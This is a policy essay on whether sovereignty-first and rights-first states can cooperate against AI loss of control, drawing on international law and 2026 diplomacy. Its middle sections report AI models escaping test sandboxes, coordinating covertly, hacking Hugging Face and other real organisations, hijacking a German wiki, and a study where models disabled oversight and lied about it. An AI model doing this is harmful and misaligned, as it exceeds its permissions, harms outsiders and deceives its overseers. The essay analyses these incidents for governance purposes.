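# Loss of control over AI as a shared concern of sovereignty-first and rights-first states

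## The two groups of states, the rule of non-interference and the meaning of loss of control

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Some researchers consider this implausible, while others think it could happen and lead to human extinction. No government would want such an outcome, so even governments that agree on little else have an obvious reason to cooperate on preventing it.

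Sovereignty-first and rights-first states disagree about how much freedom a government has within its own territory, which is a more basic question than AI. Sovereignty-first states hold that each state decides how to govern AI on its own territory, and that international rules rest on equality and consent between states. Rights-first states hold that AI governance must protect individual rights that bind every government, including in its treatment of its own people. Whether the two groups can act together on loss of control depends partly on politics and partly on what a few legal and technical terms mean. Diplomats often use "non-interference" far more broadly than courts do, and the meaning of "control" is no clearer.

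### Two orderings of priorities

Neither camp rejects the other's main value. China wrote human rights into its constitution in 2004, and no member of the European Union (EU) has renounced sovereignty. They differ over which value takes priority when the two conflict, as when a government silences its critics in the name of public order and foreigners object. A sovereignty-first government replies that this is an internal matter, while a rights-first government holds that the critics' rights limit what any state may do to them.

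China is the clearest sovereignty-first case. *Decoding China Dictionary* (Bandurski, Drinhausen and colleagues, 2025), a critical guide to Chinese official vocabulary by outside specialists, describes sovereignty in Beijing's usage as absolute and perpetual state power over political, economic, cultural and technological activity within the country's borders. On human rights, China insists that outsiders take account of a country's level of development, culture and values, which leaves little room for international monitoring. Its leaders also rank stability, which they present as the people's collective interest, above individual rights.

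Russia belongs in the same group, and Chinese statements portray the two countries as joint defenders of sovereignty against Western dominance. Many developing states also belong, though for their own reasons. The group is loose and includes democracies. Bandurski and colleagues, who are critical of the Chinese position, accept that it has gained ground because it addresses real grievances about Western hypocrisy and global inequality. For a former colony, sovereignty can be primarily a protection against stronger states.

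The typical rights-first states are the members of the EU and of the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. Under that convention, a person can take their own government to an international court in Strasbourg. These states have therefore accepted outside judgment of how they treat their people, which a sovereignty-first government resists. Membership is only a rough guide to conduct, since Russia belonged to the Council until 2022, when the other members expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine.

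The United States fits neither description well. It has long criticised other governments over human rights but is reluctant to let outsiders judge its own behaviour. Its dispute with Nicaragua in the 1980s showed both tendencies. In 1985 Congress cited Nicaragua's human rights record and political ideology in explaining American support for armed rebels there. That January, the US government had told the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations (UN), that it would take no further part in the case Nicaragua had brought against it. More recently, the United States has retreated from multilateral cooperation under President Trump, which makes it harder still to group with rights-first states, since they work largely through international institutions.

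### The legal rule of non-interference

Governments that invoke non-interference often cite the UN Charter, but the relevant provision, Article 2(7), restricts only the UN itself. It bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, with an exception for enforcement measures by the Security Council. The International Court of Justice noted in 1986 that the Charter does not spell out a duty of non-intervention between states. The court found that duty instead in customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe that they must.

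Part of their evidence was the UN General Assembly's 1970 *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations*. Its preamble recalls the duty of states to refrain from "military, political, economic or any other form of coercion" against another state's political independence or territorial integrity. The United States had dismissed a 1965 declaration as a statement of political intention, not law. The International Court of Justice observed that American diplomats made no such reservation about the 1970 declaration, although it repeated the essentials of the earlier one.

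China usually prefers a different source, the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which it set out with India in a 1954 agreement on trade with Tibet. The principles are mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The list neither defines interference nor mentions coercion, so it can support a wide or narrow reading.

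The fullest legal answer comes from *Nicaragua v. United States*, the 1986 judgment in the case that Washington had walked out of. Nicaragua complained that the United States had mined its ports, attacked its oil installations and trained and armed the rebels known as the contras. In paragraph 205 the International Court of Justice set a test with two parts, both of which a complaining state must satisfy:

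- The intervention must bear on a matter that each state may decide freely. The judges gave as examples a country's foreign policy and the kind of political, economic, social or cultural order it adopts.
- The intervening state must use coercion. This element, they wrote, "forms the very essence of" prohibited intervention.

The judges said they were defining only the aspects of the principle needed to resolve the dispute. Arming rebels is an easy case, but the judgment gives much less guidance on milder pressure. Its treatment of trade suggests that the threshold is high. The court did not regard the American economic measures, which included a full trade embargo, as a breach of the customary rule of non-intervention. It instead condemned the embargo under the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

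The judges found that states had not developed a general right to intervene on behalf of an opposition whose cause seemed especially worthy, so good motives do not create an exception to the rule of non-interference. They also refused to treat a state's adherence to any particular doctrine as a violation of international law. On these two points, the judgment favours the sovereignty-first side.

The International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment, however, gives sovereignty-first states less than they might want on human rights. The court said that a state without a specific legal commitment on human rights could still not violate them with impunity. Where states have signed human rights conventions, monitoring should follow the arrangements in those conventions, and force is never an appropriate means. But the court accepted that the United States might form its own view of conditions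 in Nicaragua. A critical report, a hostile speech or a vote of condemnation is not coercive, so it does not breach the rule of non-interference.

In everyday diplomacy, states use a much broader idea of non-interference. According to Bandurski and colleagues, China envisions a global community in which countries follow their own paths, cooperate where they wish and refrain from criticising each other. Chinese officials tend to answer human rights complaints by accusing critics of "politicisation" or a Cold War mentality. The Chinese government does not always hold itself to this broad standard. According to a museum in Nantes, Chinese authorities tried in 2020 to censor its exhibition on Genghis Khan and rewrite its account of Mongolian history.

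Because the two usages differ, an AI proposal can be compatible with the legal rule and still seem like meddling to a sovereignty-first government. A negotiator who shows that the proposal is lawful has not yet answered the political complaint.

### Why a treaty does not surrender sovereignty

A state's freedom to decide a matter for itself includes the freedom to bind itself. The classic authority is the dispute over the steamship *Wimbledon*, which German officials refused passage through the Kiel Canal in March 1921 while it was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the vessels of all nations at peace with it. Germany replied that it was neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, and that its rights as a neutral were so essential to its sovereignty that it could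 not have renounced them in advance.

In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected the idea that a state abandons its sovereignty by making a treaty. Its judges agreed that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but reasoned that only a sovereign can make one. The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952), from the yearbook of its International Law Commission, likewise calls entering international engagements "an attribute of State sovereignty". The 1923 judges also said that a restriction on sovereignty should be interpreted narrowly when it is in doubt, though never against its plain words. This rule may reassure cautious governments.

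*Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a legal study of the case, describes the ruling as having circumvented the tension between sovereignty and international rules, which seems accurate. The ruling establishes that a state may bind itself, but the state's promise still constrains it afterwards, and Germany had accepted the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power. A government that remembers stronger states forcing treaties on it, as China's does, can endorse the principle and still ask how freely it would be signing a particular treaty.

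In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning even to domestic elections. It found no obstacle to a state making a binding commitment about free elections on its own territory, since a state that is free to decide how it consults its people is also free to accept limits on that choice. The court also held that no rules limit the level of a state's armaments except those the state itself accepts, by treaty or otherwise. This implies that international law would not prevent an agreement on dangerous AI systems, but would not impose one on governments that have not consented.

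### What counts as loss of control

The most widely shared definition of loss of control comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This excludes systems that are merely unreliable, such as a chatbot that gives false answers or an AI agent that deletes the wrong files, because their operators can still switch them off.

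Loss of control would require three conditions at once. First, the system must have the relevant capabilities, such as concealing its behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to shut it down. Second, it must have a propensity to use those capabilities against human control. The usual worry is misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues cite a simple example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. Third, the system must have the opportunity, which depends on what people connect it to. An AI with access to cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

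Laboratory studies have produced small versions of the behaviour. In one study, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. AI has become considerably more capable since then, so that judgment needs regular revision. The definition of loss of control does not depend on it.

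Loss of control over AI can be gradual, though people often picture it as sudden. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control erodes. This distinction does not match sudden and gradual loss exactly, since an AI system could also undermine its overseers slowly. The 2026 report concentrates on active loss. Other researchers have studied gradual loss in much more depth. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises work on how economies, cultures and states could each drift away from human preferences without any AI seizing power.

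Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, and this has long been possible. The argument has some force, but it would make diplomacy difficult because gradual loss occurs in a country's economy, culture and political institutions, almost exactly the subjects that the *Nicaragua* judges listed as each state's own to decide. A government concedes much less by signing a text about AI systems evading their operators than by signing one about how its society should use AI. Active loss is therefore the better candidate for a common agenda, even if gradual loss turns out to be the larger problem.

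Misuse also differs from loss of control, because the system is doing what somebody wants, as when a criminal uses AI to attack a hospital's computers or a security service uses it to track dissidents. Bengio and colleagues therefore put malicious use in its own category of risk and loss of control under malfunctions. The two can overlap, because a person could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to escape human control. Such a case begins as misuse and becomes loss of control once nobody, including the person who started it, can bring the system back under control.

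The word "anyone" in the definition also leaves open the political question of who holds control. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group may be in control of a situation while another has lost it. An AI system that obeys a government perfectly is under control by the 2026 definition, whatever the citizens think of it. In Chinese policy language, "controllable" AI can also refer to political control or independence from foreign suppliers, as well as technical safety.

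Experts, not governments, wrote this definition. The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers. The United States and Russia are not listed among the nominating states, although many of the writers work at American institutions. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. China's nomination is therefore good evidence that Beijing was willing to take part in a scientific process about these risks, but it does little to show that Beijing has adopted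 the definition as policy.

### Words, commitments and checking

"Acting together" is too vague to test because it can mean that states use the same words about loss of control, make the same commitments, or share a way to check whether each side keeps them.

Shared wording is the easiest evidence of common ground to find and to overrate. The test is whether governments from both groups have endorsed a text that treats AI escaping human control as a danger, and whether they mean the same thing by it. Bandurski and colleagues give good reason to ask the second question. In the UN's definition of the rule of law, the state itself is accountable to the law. The Chinese term that official translators render as "rule of law", *fazhi*, describes a legal system under the leadership of the Communist Party. Two delegations could therefore sign a sentence containing that phrase and understand it differently.

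Track I talks are official talks between governments, and only they can commit a state to anything. Track II talks are unofficial talks between scientists, former officials and other experts, who can use them to try out wording and proposals.

Governments have a shared commitment when they undertake to do or refrain from something in terms definite enough for others to recognise a breach. The commitment need not be a treaty, but a political promise differs from a legal one. In 1979 Nicaragua's revolutionary leaders announced that they would hold free elections, and the United States later accused them of breaking that promise. The International Court of Justice found that the pledge was essentially political and had no legal force.

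The judges added that even if the pledge had been binding, Nicaragua had made it to the Organization of American States, and only that organisation, not the United States, had the right to monitor it. Likewise, a state's promise about AI would not by itself give other governments the right to inspect a company or a data centre. The parties would have to agree separately on who may inspect, what they may see and what happens if they find a violation. Without such an agreement, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence services and whatever the other side chooses to publish.

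## The case that loss of control fits non-interference

A government that promises to keep the AI systems on its territory under control gives up some freedom. If other governments make the same promise, it also gains protection from their systems. Supporters of a common agenda can therefore present action on loss of control as a defence of sovereignty. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI system that escapes control in one country can harm countries that had no part in building it.
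2. Such harm violates the sovereignty of the countries that suffer it.
3. Every government, whatever its values, wants to keep control of its own territory.
4. Duties to prevent the harm therefore protect sovereignty, and a government can accept them without accepting anyone else's political values.

The evidence that harm can cross borders improved considerably in 2026. The legal claim needs rewording. The claim about what governments want is true but proves less than it seems to.

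### Evidence that the harm can cross borders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It meant to keep the models isolated from the internet, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way out, passed messages to each other through an internal server and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for answers to the test. Without any human directing them to, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

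The news led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment let them connect, and they treated real companies as part of the exercise. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although one older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

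These incidents show AI systems harming outsiders, but they are weaker evidence of harm across borders. The best-known attack ran from one American company to another, since Hugging Face is American, as Sherman (2026) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Anthropic did not name its victims' countries. The clearest cross-border case is a smaller one from spring 2026, when OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI later reported the incident to the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission was already in talks with both companies over the July disclosures, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A disused website is a minor loss, but the same methods would work on a hospital or ministry in any country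 with an internet connection.

None of this was loss of control in the strict sense, because people regained control. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) mentions a "handful of cynics" who accused OpenAI of raising a false alarm. Their accusation is hard to believe, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI admitted its part, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour independently.

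The incidents therefore support the limited claim that capable systems can leave a developer's test environment and attack strangers, and that national borders do not stop them. Harm on a national scale from a system that nobody can shut down remains an inference, but a reasonable one, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

### The duty not to harm other states

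The rule of non-interference does not itself cover this kind of harm, because a runaway AI system is not a state coercing another state. A better legal basis is the no-harm rule, under which a state must not let anyone use its territory to cause serious harm to other states.

The rule's best-known source is an arbitration between the United States and Canada. In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. The tribunal's final award, in 1941, held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal set rules for how the smelter had to operate, and it held Canada responsible even though a company owned the smelter. That second holding is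 useful for AI because private companies build most of the advanced systems.

In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice said that states have a broader duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and 44 people had died. The court did not establish who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships.

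Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. The court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. The rule therefore suits a sovereignty-first government very well, because a state that suffers harm has a claim against the state where the harm began, but no right to enter that state's territory and deal with the danger itself.

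Under later law, a state that takes proper care to prevent harm but fails has not breached its duty. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the court said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant environmental damage to another state. The second step of the argument should therefore be that a state violates other states' rights if it fails to take reasonable care to stop AI systems on its territory from harming them. The AI system itself cannot breach international law, because it has no duties under it.

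Governments from both camps have already accepted a similar idea for cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. But that norm is voluntary, and it may not cover an AI system that acts on its own, because an internationally wrongful act is by definition an act of a state.

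A Chinese official has also linked sovereignty with runaway technology. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, warned in March 2026 that "using AI as a tool to violate the sovereignty of other nations" was among the practices that risked "technological runaway", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. But Jiang was criticising the American military's deliberate use of AI, and his remark does not commit Beijing to a duty to prevent accidents.

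### Where the legal analogy is weak

The *Corfu Channel* judgment depended on what Albania knew. With AI, a government may know nothing until the harm is over. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but the company did not discover them until late July. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A useful duty would have to make governments require companies to look for such incidents, which goes further than the 1949 judgment.

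It may also be unclear which state owes the duty. The Trail tribunal dealt with fumes from a single, obvious source, a smelter. An AI system could copy itself to servers in several countries. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the original developer, the person who altered the model and the computer running it might be in three different states. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the British government's AI Security Institute in which an American model, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. If those actions had harmed somebody in a third country, the victim's government could have complained to Britain, the United States or both.

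The type of harm matters too. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted draft articles on preventing harm across borders, limited to harm with physical consequences. They would probably cover an AI system shutting down a power grid, but might not cover one stealing a government's data. The articles do suit loss of control well in that they apply to a low probability of disastrous harm as well as to a high probability of lesser harm, so a state could not escape the duty to prevent harm merely by arguing that a disaster was unlikely.

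Both older cases ended with an order to pay compensation. Compensation would mean little if loss of control caused irreversible harm, so only the preventive part of the duty has much value here. The law supports that part in principle but does not specify how a government should contain an AI model, so states would have to work out the details in an agreement.

### Whether governments want this protection enough to act

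All governments want to control their own territory, and several writers think that this is enough to bring rivals together. The Center for American Progress (2026), a centre-left American think tank, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* that the two countries do not need to trust each other, so long as both understand how severe the risk is. The report, published before official talks expected in September 2026, says that the Communist Party's core interest is to stay in power. It argues that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule, so cooperation would be "a cold-blooded calculation in the service of regime preservation".

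The report suggests that the Party is less worried about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it can manage, than about an American company releasing a model too early under pressure from competitors and investors. This is plausible but thinly supported. The main evidence is a speech in July 2026 in which Xi Jinping called on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", but the passages that the Center for American Progress quotes do not mention American companies. Some further support comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, which found that some Chinese commentators quickly presented the Hugging Face attack as another case of dangerous American AI losing control.

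Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), makes a similar argument in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He writes that a shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible, as it did for the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. The parallel is imperfect. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, points out that nuclear arms control dealt mainly with states threatening other states, whereas AI also brings dangers from misaligned systems and non-state groups, and competing private companies drive its development in the United States.

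Chinese specialists have made the case too. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter issue from the consultancy Concordia AI, summarises the views of several and notes that they do not speak for the government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A year earlier, Fu had told a closed meeting in Paris that if China and the United States worked together, "they can always find a way to control the machine", Zhao reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Fu was pessimistic about whether they would.

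In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay warning that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance. That may be realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle that states are equal. The same week, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

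Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, warned in an article of 12 May, summarised by AI Safety in China, that one government might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, posted two days later, Xiao (2026) adds that governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as systems become more autonomous and opaque, and that this uncertainty could itself be dangerous in a crisis. Governments therefore have a reason to warn each other even if they doubt that AI could ever escape human control for good, because even a small escape could start a conflict.

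Governments want to control their territory, but it is less certain that they believe the risk from AI is real and near. In China the signs are mixed. *Forum*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, identifies Xi's July speech as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about misaligned systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that their immediate priority was economic growth. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that the subject had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials had not made up their minds about it. Expectations about timing also differ. According to AI Safety in China, the Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Yaqin said in a lecture published in March 2026 that truly autonomous, human-level AI was 15 to 20 years away. An official who shares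 that forecast could take the risk seriously without considering it urgent.

American opinion is just as divided. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. But on 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists four dangers that worry governments across political systems and describes unpredictable autonomous systems as the most debated.

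Bessent's remark shows how a government can fear loss of control and still do little about it. If it fears a rival's lead more than an accident, it will accept a greater risk of an accident to stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counters that an AI far more intelligent than humans might escape its makers and dominate everyone, including the state that won the race. Governments that believed this would have a strong reason to stop racing, but Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The July incidents provided some evidence, though of a much smaller problem. For now, the shared interest in survival is probably strong enough to support undemanding duties, such as warning other governments about an escape. Neither government has yet been willing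 to accept more demanding ones, such as slowing development.

### One duty written in two ways

Even a cheap duty can fail because of how its authors write it. Suppose that State A wants to prevent a repeat of the July incidents and is worried about developers in State B. It could make this demand:

> State B shall change its law so that developers of advanced AI must obtain a licence, pass safety tests that State A has approved and report any escape to State A.

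Or it could propose a duty for both:

> Each state shall ensure, by legal means of its own choice, that developers on its territory test advanced AI systems only in secure isolation. If a system escapes and reaches another state, the state of origin shall notify that state within 72 hours of learning of the escape.

The first version is not necessarily unlawful, since a demand alone is not coercion. But it specifies what State B's law must say and places no duty on State A. Cai Cuihong had already rejected this kind of arrangement, writing that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessment and compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster went further in August 2026. It said that before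 any substantive talks, the United States must prove that its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese experts ask why the United States leads the conversation on AI safety when it lacks a basic federal framework.

The second version resolves most of these complaints, because both states take on the same duty and each carries it out through its own laws and officials. This should suit Washington too. When the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the United States objected that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate", which is close to a sovereignty-first position. The duty would also build on existing rules. The GCSP article notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including those involving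 loss of control, that New York gives them about 72 hours to report, and that Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. A treaty would mainly have to ensure that such reports reach the foreign governments that need them.

The second version is less precise. Each state decides for itself what "secure isolation" means, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic wrongly believed that their test environments were secure. A government could comply in good faith and still let a dangerous system escape. The 72 hours begin only when a state learns of an escape, so a government could avoid having to report by never looking for one. State A also gives up the power to approve the tests, and would need some other way to check compliance.

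The same wording would also burden states unequally. Few states have companies that build the most capable models, so most would promise little and receive a good deal of protection. China's leading companies release many open-weight models, and a model released legally in China might escape control on a computer in Brazil. The second version does not settle whether China or Brazil would then be the "state of origin".

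Negotiators could fill some of these gaps with a common technical standard for isolation, written by specialists from both countries. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes a joint working group that could start on this, and includes testing methods and incident reporting among the areas where the two sides might converge. But a detailed standard would determine what each state's law must contain. The shared duty would resemble the demand it replaced more closely as it became more exact, although both states would have written it and both would have to obey it.

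## The sovereignty-first objection to shared safety rules

Safety rules that apply equally to every state can still favour the states that wrote them. Sovereignty-first governments fear that the countries with the most advanced AI will decide what counts as dangerous and write the rules accordingly. Those countries could then cite safety as a reason to keep chips, models and skilled people from everyone else. If so, shared safety rules would be a form of containment, and a poorer country that signed them would be helping to restrict its own access to AI.

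### Whoever defines the danger writes the rules

The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese research body, makes this case, which China Policy summarises in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. The institute credits common security to China and says the United States wants "exclusive absolute security" for itself. It cites China's position at the UN that a small number of developed countries must not dictate global AI rules. China also told the UN that development is a fundamental human right in the digital era. On this view, a safety rule that kept a poor country from using AI would violate rights as well as sovereignty. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping made the same complaint in July 2026, when he opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI.

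Part of the worry is that a government with no laboratory comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's cannot easily tell whether a reported danger is real, exaggerated or merely convenient. Much of what the world knows about the escapes of July 2026 came from those two companies, and the outside groups that investigated OpenAI's models are also American. Commercial rivalry makes this worse. Ng and Chan note that Anthropic and other American companies have accused Chinese developers of illicit "distillation", training a model on the outputs of somebody else's. Beijing calls the charge groundless. To a Chinese official, a company that warns about dangerous models is therefore also a competitor with a grievance against Chinese developers.

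American policy has given the objection some basis. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under the same rules, Americans needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A year later President Biden ordered American developers to report the results of their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2025 his Commerce Department used the same safety-reporting threshold to decide which closed models companies would need a licence to export. The 2025 rule also divided countries into close allies with few limits, a large middle group with caps on chip imports, and a group including China that would get almost nothing.

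President Trump revoked the safety order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department dropped the three-tier rule that May. The department had justified its controls mainly by military use, weapons and cyberattacks, and said little about AI escaping human control. The Trump administration also does not seem to be looking for safety pretexts. At a UN meeting in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States now openly restricts technology to compete. The fear of containment is therefore well founded, but the narrower claim that safety rules are the means of containment rests mostly on a policy that the United States has abandoned, though a later administration could revive it.

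### Sovereignty in Chinese and BRICS texts

China set out its position in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry wrote that suppliers of AI products and services to another country should respect that country's sovereignty, obey its laws and accept its jurisdiction. It opposed using a lead in AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". It also objected to exclusive groups and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development. China was still using this text in November 2025, when it submitted the initiative again as its contribution to a UN commission on science and technology, according to UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

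The interference the ministry had in mind is misuse, not loss of control. But the sentence about suppliers may apply more widely than its drafters intended. If a foreign supplier must obey local law, Brazil or Kenya can set safety conditions for Chinese models sold there, and China has already said that its companies should comply.

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted global governance to "respect sovereignty", operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter, and meet the needs of developing countries. Three weeks later China released the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes AI as a possible "international public good" that brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.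 Its principles include respect for sovereignty, development, fairness, and AI that is secure and controllable. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian group that includes China, Russia and India, have also agreed to coordinate AI rules and standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

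These texts use "sovereignty" for different purposes. The 2023 text used it to protect countries against foreign AI products and propaganda, while the BRICS leaders used it mainly to keep regulation under national control. Both uses are compatible with a duty that each state carries out through its own law, but not with a foreign licensing authority.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built an institution around these ideas. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. According to TNW, 12 of the signatories were Asian and 10 were African, and the others included Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran,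 Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November Beijing counted 38 founding members, one more than these announcements account for.

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who has reviewed the agreement article by article, worries that an organisation with so few members would hardly be multilateral.

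The agreement is brief on safety. The last of the four purposes in Article 2 is to address AI risks collectively while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The other three are to make AI available to all, create a non-discriminatory environment for its development and close the gap between countries that have it and those that do not. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and lists functions such as matching suppliers with users, building capacity, supporting open-source development and aligning governance rules and technical standards. Nothing in Magliveras's account of the purposes and functions concerns loss of control, incident reports or inspections. The Zhongjiao institute credits WAICO with more, including work on classifying the risks of large models and responding to AI attacks across borders. Members could perhaps develop such work from the function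 of aligning rules, but they would not have to.

Chinese officials describe the agreement's stance on sovereignty in fairly mild terms. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". Yicai's *World AI Cooperation Organization to Focus on Three Areas of Work* (2026), a news item based on state television, adds that members will uphold sovereign equality and mutual respect, and that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. Neither account mentions non-interference. That term comes from a commentary by CGTN (2025), China's international state broadcaster, which said the organisation had non-interference "at the core of its mission"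 a year before anyone signed the agreement.

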